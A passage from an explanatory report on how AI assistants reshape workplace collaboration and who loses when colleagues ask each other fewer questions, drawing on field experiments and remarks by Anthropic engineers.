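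A trial in a real workplace found the opposite. Innovative Human Capital's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* describes how Büchsenschuss and co-authors (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm, randomly giving some teams an assistant with access to the firm's own knowledge. Employees with the assistant became substantially more central in the firm's networks for collaborating and sharing knowledge, perhaps because getting good answers from it made them better people to ask. Wu's consultants also gained more varied contacts after they started using a search tool, though that tool pointed them to people.

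The studies may disagree because they measure different things. An AI assistant can answer many of the small questions people would otherwise ask colleagues, while giving them more to discuss on larger ones. A registered field experiment, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, is due to run until February 2027 and will measure how often workers with and without AI consult teammates and supervisors.

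### Who loses when colleagues ask less

The first people at risk are those whom others come to for information, such as the slower clerk at the insurance office. The interviews suggest that they get fewer questions. No study has measured whether their employers then value them less, but many employers may not notice the change, because they never knew about the questions in the first place. Wu's consultants with more varied information also weren't detectably safer from layoffs, even though they tended to bill more. AI is mostly replacing the exchange of information, so it may reduce what a well-informed person earns for the firm more than it reduces their job security.

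The questions that colleagues still ask each other go to some people more than others. One Anthropic engineer described having a lot of knowledge about how the team's code works that Claude lacks by default. Colleagues will probably keep coming to people like this until someone writes down what they know.

Newcomers could lose more, because asking questions is one of the main ways they meet people. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. That is one person's impression, and the rest of the argument is inference. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, newcomers who quickly learned to write like their colleagues were less likely to lose their jobs. If they learn this by talking to colleagues, fewer conversations should slow them down. They could use AI to imitate the house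 style, but that wouldn't help them get to know their colleagues.

Employers may also give newcomers fewer partners. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals working on new product ideas with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. Managers may therefore staff a project with one person instead of two. That person would miss out on weeks of getting to know a partner, and may finish the project without anyone to vouch for the work.

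That would matter most where managers can't tell who did what. If two people hand in equally good reports and either could have come from a chatbot, a colleague who says "that was her idea, I was there" gives the manager information that the report no longer does. The formula at the start of this section gives the same result, since an expectation based on other people's opinions counts for more as the record of someone's work becomes less reliable. Nobody has measured whether sponsors have become more important since AI arrived. If they have, the advantage goes to people who made their friends before colleagues stopped asking each other questions. Those are mostly long-serving staff, including some whose output is low.
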